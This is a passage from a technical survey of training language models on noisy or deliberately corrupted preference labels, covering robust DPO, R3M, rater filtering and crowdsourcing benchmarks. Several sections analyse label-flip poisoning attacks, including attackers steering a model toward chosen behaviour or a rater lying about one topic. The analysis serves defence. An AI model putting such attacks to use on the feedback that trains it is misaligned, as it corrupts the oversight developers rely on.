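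$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a flip rate of 0.2, the weights are 1.33 on the recorded label and −0.33 on its reverse. The correct label is recorded 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the wrong label's average weight is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The flips therefore cancel out on average, without anyone having to identify which labels were flipped.

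The drawback is a noisier loss. Suppose the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the model already scores the better response 3 points higher, so the clean loss is 0.05. Robust DPO gives a loss of −0.95 if the label is right and 4.05 if it is reversed, which also averages 0.05 at this flip rate. These two losses differ by 5, whereas under ordinary DPO they would differ by 3. In general, the correction multiplies the difference by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.67 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 5 at a flip rate of 0.4.

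Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained model's error grows by the same factor. Robust DPO therefore needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to match the accuracy of DPO on clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. Their guarantee on the final model's quality applies to simplified language models whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, and it assumes that the starting model's responses are varied enough to be informative.

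The proof assumes a known flip rate, which in practice developers would have to tune on held-out data. Setting it too high can exaggerate raters' preferences. If the true flip rate is 0.1, an 80% preference appears in the data as 74%, and a developer who corrects for a rate of 0.2 will turn that into 90%. If there are no flips and 90% of raters prefer A, the same correction gives a target probability of 117%. No model can reach that, so training keeps widening the gap between A and the alternative.

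The labels alone give only weak evidence about the flip rate, because 68% agreement could come from an 80% preference with a flip rate of 0.2 or a 68% preference with no flips. Agreement on the most obvious comparisons is one clue, since a flip rate of 0.2 limits it to about 80%. A single rate is also unrealistic, since people make more mistakes on hard pairs. *RE-PO*, a more recent method, instead uses expectation-maximization to estimate how likely each label is to be correct.

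### An outlier term for each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, make a different assumption, namely that most labels are clean and a few can be wrong in any way at all. Their method, R3M, gives each label $i$ an extra number $\delta_i$ that can account for a surprising choice without any change in the reward model. The probability of the recorded choice becomes $\sigma(z_i+\delta_i)$, where $z_i$ is the reward model's lead for the chosen response. The loss for each label is

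$$-\log\sigma(z_i+\delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

The penalty $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, discourages the model from explaining away every label. For a fixed reward model, the best value of the outlier term has a simple formula:

$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\log\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - z_i,\; 0\right\}$$

Training alternates between computing these terms and updating the reward model, which adds almost no computing time. The outlier terms limit the strength of any label's push on the reward model to $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a label that matches the model's current prediction gets no outlier term. If a label contradicts that prediction, the term cancels the disagreement, so the label pushes with a strength of 0.5 however badly it fits.

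The table compares the methods on a pair where every careful rater prefers the same response and the model already scores it 3 points higher. "Push" means how strongly one label moves the model toward the response the rater chose. The last column averages over labels with a flip rate of 0.2, and a negative number means training narrows the correct gap.

| Loss | Push from a correct label | Push from a reversed label | Net push toward the better response |
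|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| Label smoothing | −0.15 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| Robust DPO | 0.38 | 1.29 | +0.05 |
| R3M with λ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.06 |

With clean labels, the net push under ordinary DPO would be +0.05, and only robust DPO reproduces it. Robust DPO pushes harder on every label, right or wrong, and relies on the correct labels outnumbering the wrong ones. Label smoothing weakens every push. At this flip rate, robust DPO's push never falls below 0.33, so if each pair has only one label, a flexible enough model can keep lowering its loss by growing more certain of every label, including the wrong ones. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

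Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of R3M's reward estimates is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\text{number of bad labels} + \text{number of rewards to estimate}}{\text{number of labels}}$$

The bound goes to zero only if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If a tenth of the raters are bad and everyone keeps working, a tenth of the labels stay bad, and the bound never falls below a fixed level. The guarantee also holds for ordinary reward training, because R3M reduces to it under the penalty that the theorem uses. Increasing an outlier term always adds more to the penalty than it subtracts from the rest of the loss, so every outlier term is zero.

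### When an attacker chooses which labels to corrupt

Some error is unavoidable when an attacker chooses the bad labels. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a short argument that carries over to preferences. Suppose an attacker controls a tenth of the labels. In one world, every honest rater prefers A and the attacker always answers B. In another, 90% of honest raters prefer A and the attacker also answers A 90% of the time. In both worlds, 90% of the labels favour A. No method can tell these worlds apart, so any estimate of A's support among honest raters is at least 5 percentage points off in one of them, however many labels the developer collects.

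Similar limits apply to learning which answers are right. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that if an attacker controls each training example with probability $b$, no method can guarantee an error rate below $b/(1-b)$, which is 11% when $b$ is 0.1. In a later version of the problem, the attacker inspects the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt, and the limit rises to $2b$, or 20% for the same $b$. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that both limits hold regardless of the amount of data.

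To see where the 20% comes from, suppose that questions about one company make up a fifth of a dataset. An attacker who can reverse any tenth of the dataset's labels can reverse half of the labels on those questions. Those labels are then evenly split between the two answers, so the learner may get the entire fifth wrong.

The attacker does less damage if prompts are assigned at random. With a tenth of the labels overall, they then control about a tenth on every topic, which is enough to reverse the majority only on comparisons where fewer than 56% of honest raters agree. A single rater may still be decisive on a topic with very few labels.

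Recent papers give guarantees for training on corrupted preferences. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker alter any fraction $b$ of the preference data, including the responses themselves. The method keeps the fraction $1-b$ of pairs whose labels are most likely under the current reward model, refits the model on those pairs, and repeats until the fit stops improving. This amounts to filtering individual labels during training without judging the raters, and it requires a value for $b$.

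How close the trained model comes to the best one depends on how well the data cover the behaviour it needs to learn. With thorough coverage, the shortfall in reward is nearly proportional to $b$, the fraction of the data that is bad. Under weaker conditions, Mandal and colleagues prove bounds that grow with $\sqrt{b}$ or $b^{1/4}$. When 1% of the data are bad, $b$, $\sqrt{b}$ and $b^{1/4}$ are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, and each is multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the problem. A small amount of corruption can therefore cause a large shortfall if the data cover the needed behaviour poorly.

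*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adapts DPO to resist an attacker who reverses labels to steer the model toward a chosen behaviour. A label normally pushes the model toward one response with strength $\sigma(-z)$, and reversing it pushes the model toward the other with strength $\sigma(z)$. These strengths add up to 1, so when the responses have fixed features, the total effect of a flip depends on the pair and not on what the model has learned. The paper's Trim-K method removes the $K$ pairs with the highest impact, while Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but down-weights those in the high-impact region.

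Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, published in September, study a system that learns while it collects feedback. After each of $K$ attempts at a task, a comparison between the attempt and a fixed reference produces one label. An attacker sees the honest label and may reverse it, up to $C$ times in total. Ni and Lai assume that rewards are linear in $d$ known features. If the goal is a high average reward, the total reward lost relative to the best possible behaviour is then at most of the order

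$$d\sqrt{K} + dC$$

The $d\sqrt{K}$ term is the loss from ordinary learning, and the $dC$ term is the loss added by the attack. With 10,000 attempts, 100 flips can add as much loss as learning itself, though they are only 1% of the labels. If the attacker keeps flipping 1% of the labels as $K$ grows, the guaranteed bound on loss per attempt never goes to zero.

The method gives less weight to unfamiliar kinds of comparison, where a false label would shift the estimate most. It sets each weight before the label arrives, so an attacker can't use a label to change that label's weight. The developer must supply an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. If the goal is to improve the worst 5% of outcomes instead of the average, the bound on the loss from the attack becomes 20 times as large, while the ordinary loss from learning becomes only about 4.5 times as large.

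### When the bad labels come from a limited group of raters

An attacker who must act through particular raters is more constrained, because each rater leaves a pattern. Suppose 70% of people prefer a certain kind of response, and each rater gives 100 labels on such comparisons. Honest raters will choose it about 70 times, usually give or take 5. A saboteur who never chooses it stands out immediately. To go unnoticed, a saboteur has to stay within the normal scatter, perhaps choosing it 61 times. If a tenth of the raters do this, the overall share falls by less than one percentage point.

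Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, turned this idea into a precise limit. Let $b$ now be the fraction of raters who are bad, $k$ the number of labels per rater, and $h$ the most that any honest rater's preferences differ from those of the population. Even with infinitely many raters, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

$$h + \frac{b}{\sqrt{k}}$$

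With $b = 0.1$, $k = 100$ and no differences among honest raters, this is 0.1/10 = 0.01. The exact theorem gives $b/\sqrt{2k}$, or 0.007. Qiao and Valiant measure error by summing the differences over all possible answers, so for a choice between two responses, 0.007 means an error of about 0.35 percentage points. The comparable limit for an attacker who can corrupt any tenth of the labels was 5 points, about 14 times as large. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this improvement depends on knowing which labels came from the same person.

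Honest disagreement and the scarcity of labels on rare topics both reduce the benefit for preference data. If honest raters differ from the population by 2.5 percentage points, $h$ is 0.05, five times as large as $b/\sqrt{k}$ in the example. Scarcity matters because $k$ counts only labels about the same quantity, and most raters give few labels on a rare topic. If each person labels only two pairs about a particular company, the limit from bad raters rises from 0.007 to 0.05, even if they label thousands of other pairs. A subtle rater can exploit this by lying only about that company.

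Reaching the limit with a practical algorithm took several more steps. Qiao and Valiant's algorithms take exponential time and match the limit only when fewer than one rater in 900 is bad. Jain and Orlitsky found a method that runs in reasonable time and works whenever fewer than half the raters are bad. It takes the median rater as a reference, scores each rater by how far they fall outside the normal scatter around it, and deletes raters with probability proportional to their scores. Each deleted rater has at least a 95% chance of being bad.

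In simulations with up to 49% bad raters, this method was nearly as accurate as one given a list of the bad raters. But its theoretical guarantee is weak because the error bound includes a factor of 100. With 10% bad raters and 100 labels per rater, the error is guaranteed only to be below 1.5, on a scale where the maximum is 2. Kamath and colleagues give a different efficient algorithm whose error is within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log(1/b)}$ of the best possible, and they show that a broad class of efficient methods can't do better.

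### Why merging the data gives up the advantage

Konstantinov and colleagues extend the analysis from estimating shares to training a model. They assume that each source, here a rater, supplies $m$ examples, that all honest raters label similar material by similar standards, and that fewer than half of the raters are bad. The bad raters may coordinate and may know everything about the data and the algorithm.

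Their method compares each pair of raters by finding the model, among all those under consideration, whose error rate differs most between the two raters' data. If even that difference is small, training on either rater's data gives similar results. The method keeps each rater who is close in this sense to at least half of the others, then trains on the data from those raters.

Because honest raters are a majority, anyone who passes must be close to at least one of them, so a saboteur can pass only by giving labels that do little harm. As with Jain and Orlitsky's deletions, this method filters raters, but its guarantee doesn't depend on identifying every bad one.

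With $N$ raters, the method's extra error compared with the best available model is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-b)Nm}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Suppose 1,000 raters, a tenth of them bad, each give 100 labels. Ignoring constants, the two terms are 0.003 and 0.01. Recruiting ten times as many raters reduces the total from 0.013 to 0.011. Asking the original raters for ten times as many labels reduces it to 0.004, and costs the same if the price per label is constant. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that for any learner, not just theirs, there are cases in which adding raters does not bring the error down to zero while the labels per rater and the bad fraction stay fixed.

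They prove a separate result about methods that merge all the labels into one dataset before training. For any such method, some combination of data and bad raters gives at least a 5% chance of an error above $b/(8(1-b))$. With 10% bad raters, that bound is 1.4%, and more data does not lower it. This holds even though the attacker can act only through those raters. Robust DPO and R3M both treat the labels as one merged dataset, so neither can use the fact that the bad labels came from a few people.

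The method of Konstantinov and colleagues is mainly a proof of what is possible. The analysis ignores computing time, and searching every possible language model for the largest difference between two raters isn't feasible. The method also assumes that honest raters are similar. A nurse who receives only medical questions might look different from the other raters, and the method could then exclude her for the same reason that a rater model would.

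### When most raters are bad

Once honest raters are no longer a majority, the ratings alone can't show whom to trust. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) explains this with a symmetry argument. Suppose 40 raters out of 100 are honest. An attacker can create 40 impostors who copy the honest raters' behaviour but shuffle the items, so that they rate a bad answer about taxes exactly as the honest raters rate a good one about necklaces. The two groups are the same size and agree equally well among themselves, so telling them apart requires knowing the true quality of some items.

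*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) generalises this approach. Even when most of the data is bad, a learner can often produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate. It can then choose among $m$ candidates using only about $\log m$ trusted examples, because each example can rule out a large share of them.

Steinhardt and colleagues apply the idea to people who score individual items between 0 and 1. A share $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, meaning that they make independent errors and rank the items roughly as the developer would. The developer wants to find the best share $q$ of the items and can accept a set whose average quality is worse than the ideal by a tolerance $\tau$. The other raters may collude in any way they like. The algorithm has four steps:

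1. It assigns each rater a random set of items and records the scores in a table with one row per rater. Most cells are empty.
2. It fills in a second table that estimates which items each rater would put in the top share $q$. These estimates should match the recorded scores, but a constraint limits how many different patterns the rows can contain.
3. The developer scores a small random sample of the items. The algorithm finds the share $\alpha$ of the rows that best match these trusted scores.
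4. It averages those rows and converts the result into a final list of items.

The second step in effect clusters the raters by their completed rows, because two people who each rated a few random items probably have none in common to compare. Reliable raters agree on the ranking, so their completed rows should be nearly identical and form one large cluster. There can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters of that size, so a few trusted scores are enough to choose between them. Each row can mark only a share $q$ of the items as good, so that a spammer who gives top scores to half of the items doesn't have more influence than an honest rater who praises only a tenth.

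The theorem requires a practical number of trusted scores but an impractical amount of work from each rater. It needs on the order of $1/(q\tau^2)$ trusted scores and, when there are as many raters as items, $1/(q\alpha^3\tau^4)$ scores per rater. If half the raters are reliable, half the items are good and the tolerance is 0.1, that comes to 200 trusted scores and 160,000 scores per rater, ignoring constants and logarithms. At 1,000 labels a week, each rater would need about three years.

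Since nobody can score more items than there are, the guarantee also requires at least 160,000 raters. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 reduces the requirement to 50 trusted scores and 10,000 per rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number of scores required per rater is probably higher than necessary, but that the number of trusted scores is close to the minimum.

In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) need far less work per rater because they choose which items to check. In a simplified case, suppose 20 raters out of 100 are always right, the other 80 can give any answer, and all 100 label the same items. If fewer than 20 raters disagree with the majority on an item, the majority includes at least one reliable rater, so its answer is correct. If 20 or more disagree, the developer asks an expert. Both sides then have at least 20 raters, and everyone on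 the wrong side is bad, so each expert answer identifies at least 20 bad raters. The developer removes them and repeats the process, which needs at most four expert answers. Any bad raters who remain no longer cause enough disagreement to require an expert.

The full method can train a classifier when 80% of raters are bad, using a number of expert answers that doesn't grow with the dataset. Zeng and Shen also extend it to comparisons between two items. But their proof requires the reliable raters' error rate to be below $\alpha/16$ on every item, which is 1.25% when a fifth of the raters are reliable ($\alpha = 0.2$). Careful raters don't meet that requirement on preference pairs where they split 70 to 30.

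In theory, feedback can be useful even when only a tiny minority of raters are good. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider raters who each give yes-or-no answers on ten random items. If the good raters make no mistakes, a developer with a fixed number of trusted answers can recover nearly all the true answers as long as more than one rater in 1,024 is good.

The number comes from the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns of answers to ten items. For any set of ten, the true pattern must appear more than one time in 1,024, because the good raters always report it. At least one other pattern must therefore appear less often than that, and the developer can rule it out. Doing this for every set of ten leaves only a few substantially different solutions, and the developer uses the trusted answers to pick the right one. If exactly one rater in 1,024 is good, the others can make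 all the patterns equally common, and the data contain no information. When good raters are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold rises to one in 357.

The method needs enough raters to cover every possible set of ten items. With 1,000 items, that is on the order of $10^{30}$ people.

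## Benchmarks on recorded crowd labels

Theory shows what each approach can achieve when its assumptions hold. Researchers test how much the choice matters with real raters by running several methods on labels a crowd has already given and scoring the results against expert answers. The comparison is fair because every method gets the same labels, but it can't measure the effect of replacing a bad rater with a better one.

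### How many raters match one expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) bought 21,690 labels for $25.82 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They collected ten labels per item on five language tasks. In one task, raters scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. On average, the combined scores of four non-experts agreed with a group of experts' scores as well as another expert's did. Two non-experts were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, nine were enough for surprise, and even ten were not enough for fear.

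Majority votes of ten raters also did well on questions with a right answer. They were 94% accurate at deciding which of two events came first and just under 90% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which experts agree 91% to 96% of the time. On 177 passages containing the word "president", the vote on the word's meaning differed from the official answer only once, and the official answer was wrong, so expert answers are an imperfect standard too.

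Snow and colleagues then weighted each vote by the rater's record on items with known answers. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on the order of events, across overlaps of two to ten votes per item. These gains are probably optimistic, because the method could use expert answers to 95% of the dataset when weighting the votes on any one item. A developer with that many expert answers would have little need for crowd labels.

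### Relabelling old items or labelling new ones

With a fixed budget, more labels per item means fewer items. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied this trade-off for training data in *Get Another Label?*. They note that when labels are cheap, preparing an item can cost considerably more than labelling it. They conclude that developers should consider buying extra labels for selected items, and that the benefit is substantial for some combinations of label quality and cost.

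If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped, robust DPO needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. This factor gives a rough estimate of when to label each item several times rather than label more items once. If raters are 80% accurate, a majority vote of three is 89.6% accurate, and by this formula one item with three labels is worth about 1.74 items with one label each. Labelling everything three times is then better value only if preparing a new item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. The threshold is 4.1 for raters who are 90% accurate and 0.7 for raters who are 60% accurate.

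A language model can write the responses for preference pairs cheaply, so this calculation often favours collecting new pairs. However, it leaves out that relabelling also lets the developer estimate which raters are reliable, because several raters label the same pairs.

A developer can also relabel only the doubtful items. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (Liao, Kar and Fidler, 2021) combines a Dawid-Skene model with an image classifier that learns from the labels collected so far. The method requests another label for an image only while the estimated risk of a wrong answer is above a threshold. On about 126,000 images in 100 classes, it reached 87.4% accuracy with an average of 0.98 labels per image, compared with 79.5% and 46.9% for two competing methods.

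Most of this experiment used simulated raters, whose error patterns came from 67 real people. Liao and colleagues also tried the more common kind of simulation, in which mistakes fall evenly across the wrong classes, and found that it made labelling look much more efficient than it is. Real people confuse particular classes with each other, and a classifier can learn those mistakes.

### Majority vote against rater models

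The broadest early comparison, *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017), tested 17 methods on five datasets. The table shows the four datasets in which raters chose from a list of answers.

| Task | Labels per item | Average rater's accuracy | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two product listings match? | 3 | 79% | 89.7% | 93.7% | 64.6–93.8% |
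| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 79% | 93.3% | 96.0% | 93.8–96.0% |
| How relevant is a document to a topic? | 4.9 | 53% | 54.2% | 61.3% | 45.3–61.6% |
| What age rating suits a website? | 8.4 | 65% | 36.0% | 36.1% | 35.3–36.5% |

On the product task, about 88% of pairs do not match, so always answering "no match" would be nearly as accurate as a majority vote. Raters easily notice when two listings differ, but they often fail to recognise a true match. Dawid-Skene's confusion matrices can capture this difference in error rates. Its advantage over majority vote is clearer on the F1 score, which combines the share of true matches that a method finds with the share of its claimed matches that are correct. Majority vote scores 59% and Dawid-Skene 72%.

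On the relevance task, which had the worst raters, the choice of model mattered more than whether to use one. Dawid-Skene scored seven points above majority vote, but ZenCrowd, which estimates a single accuracy for each rater, scored six points below it, and another model, CATD, scored nine below. ZenCrowd and CATD became less accurate once items had more than about four labels, probably because they are sensitive to poor raters.

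Strangely, every method did far worse than the average rater on the website dataset. This may be because the average counts each rater equally, while a few inaccurate raters could have supplied many of the labels. The reference answers may also be unreliable. In either case, this dataset can't be used to compare the methods.

*Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) widened the comparison to 19 datasets, 16 of which average at least five labels per item. The abstract states that most rater models do worse than majority vote when overlap is high and most raters are good, but the paper's results don't quite support this. Majority vote averaged 82.0% accuracy across the datasets, while seven of the nine earlier models averaged between 82.9% and 83.5%.

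The gains were inconsistent across datasets. Li and colleagues tested whether each of the nine models' gains over majority vote reliably outweighed its losses, and only GLAD's did at the 5% significance level. Dawid-Skene's, with a mean accuracy of 83.1%, did not. A developer who switches from majority vote to a rater model on data like these can expect accuracy to rise by about one point on average, but it may fall on any particular dataset.

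Dawid-Skene looks stronger in the 2017 study because of differences in the datasets. The code doesn't explain it, because Li and colleagues ran the earlier methods with the code that Zheng and colleagues had published. Models with a full confusion matrix did well where raters made different mistakes on different classes, as in tasks about facial expressions and birds, but badly where there was too little data to estimate the matrix. In one task, raters sorted music into ten genres, so each rater's matrix had 90 independent numbers, but the average rater supplied only 67 labels.

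Li and colleagues' own model avoids this problem by estimating one number per rater and treating each new rater as if they had already labelled, say, 15 items with a typical error rate. If that rate is 20%, a new rater starts with a weight of 15/3 = 5. Five correct answers raise the weight to 20/3, or about 6.7, and five wrong ones reduce it to 20/8 = 2.5. A short lucky streak therefore can't give anyone an enormous weight. The model tied for the highest mean accuracy, 83.5%, and beat majority vote more consistently than the others, although Li and colleagues chose the strength of that starting assumption using the same 19 datasets.

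More recent data come from a working labelling platform run by NetEase, a Chinese technology company. In *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) released about six million labels from 2,413 raters on a million three-way questions, such as which of several pictured gestures differs most from the others. With six labels per item, majority vote was 92.7% accurate, Dawid-Skene 94.8% and ZenCrowd 95.3%. Two of the ten alternative methods did worse than majority vote.

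Models were usually more accurate when Wang and colleagues fitted them separately to each batch of work. Fitted this way, ZenCrowd reached 96.7% accuracy and made fewer than half as many errors as majority vote. One likely reason is that raters' accuracy changes between batches. In some batches, a rater's accuracy differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, so an old test score can be a poor predictor of current accuracy.

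These gains may be overstated. The platform set the "true" answers using truth-inference algorithms as well as expert supervisors, so a rater model can score well partly by matching the output of a similar model.

### When a rater model is worth using

The results make more sense if we ask how much a developer could gain by knowing exactly who the bad raters are. Suppose good raters are 85% accurate, bad raters guess between two answers, and all errors are independent. The last column below gives the accuracy of a majority vote that ignores every bad rater and breaks ties at random.

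| Share of raters who guess | Labels per item | Majority vote | Majority vote without guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| 30% | 3 | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| 30% | 5 | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 11 | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 99.2% | 99.9% |

With five labels per item, knowing exactly which raters are guessing improves accuracy by almost four points if 30% of raters guess, but by less than one point if 10% do. Estimation errors can easily cancel out a gain that small, which would explain why rater models add so little when most raters are good. High overlap also limits the gain, because the vote is already nearly always right.

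Overlap alone is a poor predictor of how much rater models help, though. The NetEase data have six labels per item, and rater models still improved results by two or three points. Raters there supplied about 2,500 labels each on average, compared with 67 in the music task, which makes their accuracy much easier to estimate.

The tweet task is a different kind of exception. If 20 raters were each 79% accurate and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, and accuracy barely rose after the first ten labels, so many raters must share most of the remaining mistakes. The six methods that estimate separate error rates for "yes" and "no" all reached 96.0%, slightly higher than any other method, so part of the shared error was probably a bias toward one answer.

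### Removing spammers

Rater models already give almost no weight to people who guess, so removing them should change accuracy very little. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) tested a method that alternates between removing spammers and estimating the true labels from the remaining raters. The method builds on a score from Raykar and Yu's earlier paper, *Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2011). The score is close to 0 for someone who labels at random and close to 1 for a good rater.

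On simulated and real data, the method was at least as accurate as earlier ones while using labels from far fewer people. This is a modest benefit for a developer who has already bought the labels, but it would save money in later batches, when the developer can stop paying the spammers.

Zheng and colleagues studied whether testing raters at the start improves accuracy. On the tweet task, every rater first answered 20 gold questions, and their scores set the starting values for the rater models. Dawid-Skene's accuracy fell slightly, from 96.0% to 95.9%. On the relevance task, a simulated test raised ZenCrowd's accuracy from 48.2% to 55.2%, but Dawid-Skene's by only 0.1 points. No raters were removed for low scores, so these experiments provide little evidence about gold questions as a filter.

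The fifth dataset in the 2017 study provides a small test of tolerating bad raters. Ten people scored the emotion in each of 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100. The plain mean of their scores had an average error of 12.0, compared with 12.2 for the best rater model and 13.5 for the median. Using the median to protect against saboteurs reduced accuracy here and apparently wasn't necessary.

Saboteurs and coordinated raters are probably scarce in most of these datasets. Li and colleagues' model can't represent a rater who is wrong more often than chance, and they justify this by arguing that such raters are rare and that platforms largely screen them out using past performance. Majority vote may therefore succeed in these benchmarks partly because platforms had already filtered out bad raters before any labels were recorded.

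### Several right answers, and models trained on the labels

Almost all of these comparisons assume that each item has one right answer. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* includes tasks where several answers can be right, and compares majority vote with a score that keeps minority answers. Both methods used data with suspected spammers removed. When 15 raters marked the words in a news sentence that describe an event, majority vote had an F1 score of 0.54, compared with 0.96 for the alternative. Majority vote accepted only words that at least half of the raters had marked, or the most popular words if none reached half. It missed more than 60% of the correct words.

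On a medical task with 15 raters per sentence, the gap was smaller, at 0.85 against 0.91. The comparison somewhat favored the alternative, because its cutoff for accepting an answer was the one that worked best on the same data. Even so, the large gap on the news task shows that a developer can remove bad raters and still lose good information by forcing the rest to agree.

More accurate labels also don't necessarily produce a better model. Snow and colleagues trained a simple program to predict emotions from the words in 100 headlines and tested it on another 900. For five of the seven scores, a program trained on a single set of non-expert labels beat one trained on a single expert's labels. They suggest this is because a set of non-expert labels comes from several people, whose individual biases partly cancel out.

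Ten non-experts could not match one expert at scoring fear, but a single set of their labels trained a better program than the expert's did. For joy, seven non-experts matched the expert, but even ten sets of their labels trained a slightly worse program. All of these programs were weak (their predictions correlated with expert scores at below 0.25), so some of the differences may be due to chance.

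## Experiments that add or remove bad labels in preference training

More accurate labels are worth paying for only if they lead to a better model. Some researchers test this by corrupting a known share of the labels and training a model on the resulting data. Others clean an existing dataset and compare models trained on the original and cleaned versions. In most of these experiments, researchers judge individual labels, and in very few do they try to identify reliable raters.

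### How much harm bad labels do

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early and much-quoted experiment in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. A small language model (770 million parameters) wrote pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot replies, and a large reward model picked the better response in each pair. The researchers treated these choices as correct, then corrupted some of them before training the small model with DPO. They measured how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model.

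Adding 10 percentage points of noise can lower the win rate by up to 30 points, but this happened only when more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. Later papers quote the 30-point drop and tend to leave out that condition. Below 30% noise, another 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. This fits the theory for random flips, in which the number of labels needed grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 10% to 20% multiplies that number by 1.8, while raising it from 35% to 45% multiplies it by 9. Training still helped at 45% noise and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

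Gao and colleagues compared randomly flipped labels with errors that cluster on close pairs, and found that both did about the same harm at the same overall rate. They also tried filtering out pairs that the reward model scored as close. With a suitable cutoff, this improved the trained model when errors clustered on close pairs, even though it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help against random flips, because it removed right and wrong labels in equal proportion. This is weak evidence about filtering in general, since a filter that compared each label with the reward model's own choice would have caught every flip, although developers don't have a perfect reward model to check against.

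Errors that follow a pattern can be much more harmful than random ones. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave each pair a flip probability that depended on features such as response length, then reversed every label whose probability was above a cutoff. In one of their datasets, HH Golden, the chosen and rejected responses come from noticeably different sources. Reversing 10% of its labels this way cut DPO's win rate against the starting model from 87% to 34%, so training made the model worse. On UltraFeedback, another dataset, the same share of flips cut the win rate only from 67% to 60%.

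The difference may arise because the HH Golden pairs are easy to tell apart, and a reversed label has the largest effect when the model is already sure of the right answer. The damaged model still ranked 93.5% of clean test pairs correctly, so a developer who checked only its ranking accuracy would have missed how poor its own responses had become.

### How well tolerant losses work

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared tolerant losses with collaborative reward modelling, a method that filters labels during training. Two reward models learn side by side. Within each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels it scores as most plausible, and the other model trains on them. Using two models reduces the risk that a model will keep selecting data that confirms its own mistakes. Training also moves from easy pairs to hard ones.

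With 20% of labels flipped at random, an ordinary reward model averaged 68% accuracy on test pairs. Label smoothing and the robust loss each averaged 70%, and collaborative reward modelling averaged 74%. With 40% flipped, the ordinary model averaged 63%, label smoothing and the robust loss each averaged 62%, and collaborative reward modelling averaged 68%. Label smoothing and the robust loss therefore helped a little when 20% of labels were flipped and not at all when 40% were.

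The collaborative method's advantage is harder to interpret because it was about four points ahead of ordinary training with no added flips, and only about five points ahead with 40% of labels flipped. The method may have been removing errors already in the data, or its easy-to-hard ordering may help even when labels are clean. The paper's headline gain of 9.9 points is the largest of the five comparisons at 40% noise.

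Xu and colleagues tested a different approach, which uses features such as length to estimate the probability that each pair's label was flipped. It then trains on the exact probability of the recorded label, allowing for that chance of a flip. If the estimate is above one half, the method treats the label as reversed.

The table gives win rates for language models trained with DPO and its variants. Zhang and colleagues compare each trained model with reference answers and count only outright wins. Xu and colleagues compare each trained model with the starting model and count a tie as half a win. The figures are therefore comparable only within a row.

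| Experiment | Flipped labels | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, average of three tasks | None | 65% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| Same | 20%, random | 60% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Same | 40%, random | 53% | 45% | 54% | 65% |
| Xu and colleagues, HH Golden, 1-billion-parameter model | None | 87% | 88% | 77% | 89% |
| Same | 10%, patterned | 34% | 57% | 83% | 89% |
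| Same | 40%, patterned | 27% | 49% | 54% | 79% |
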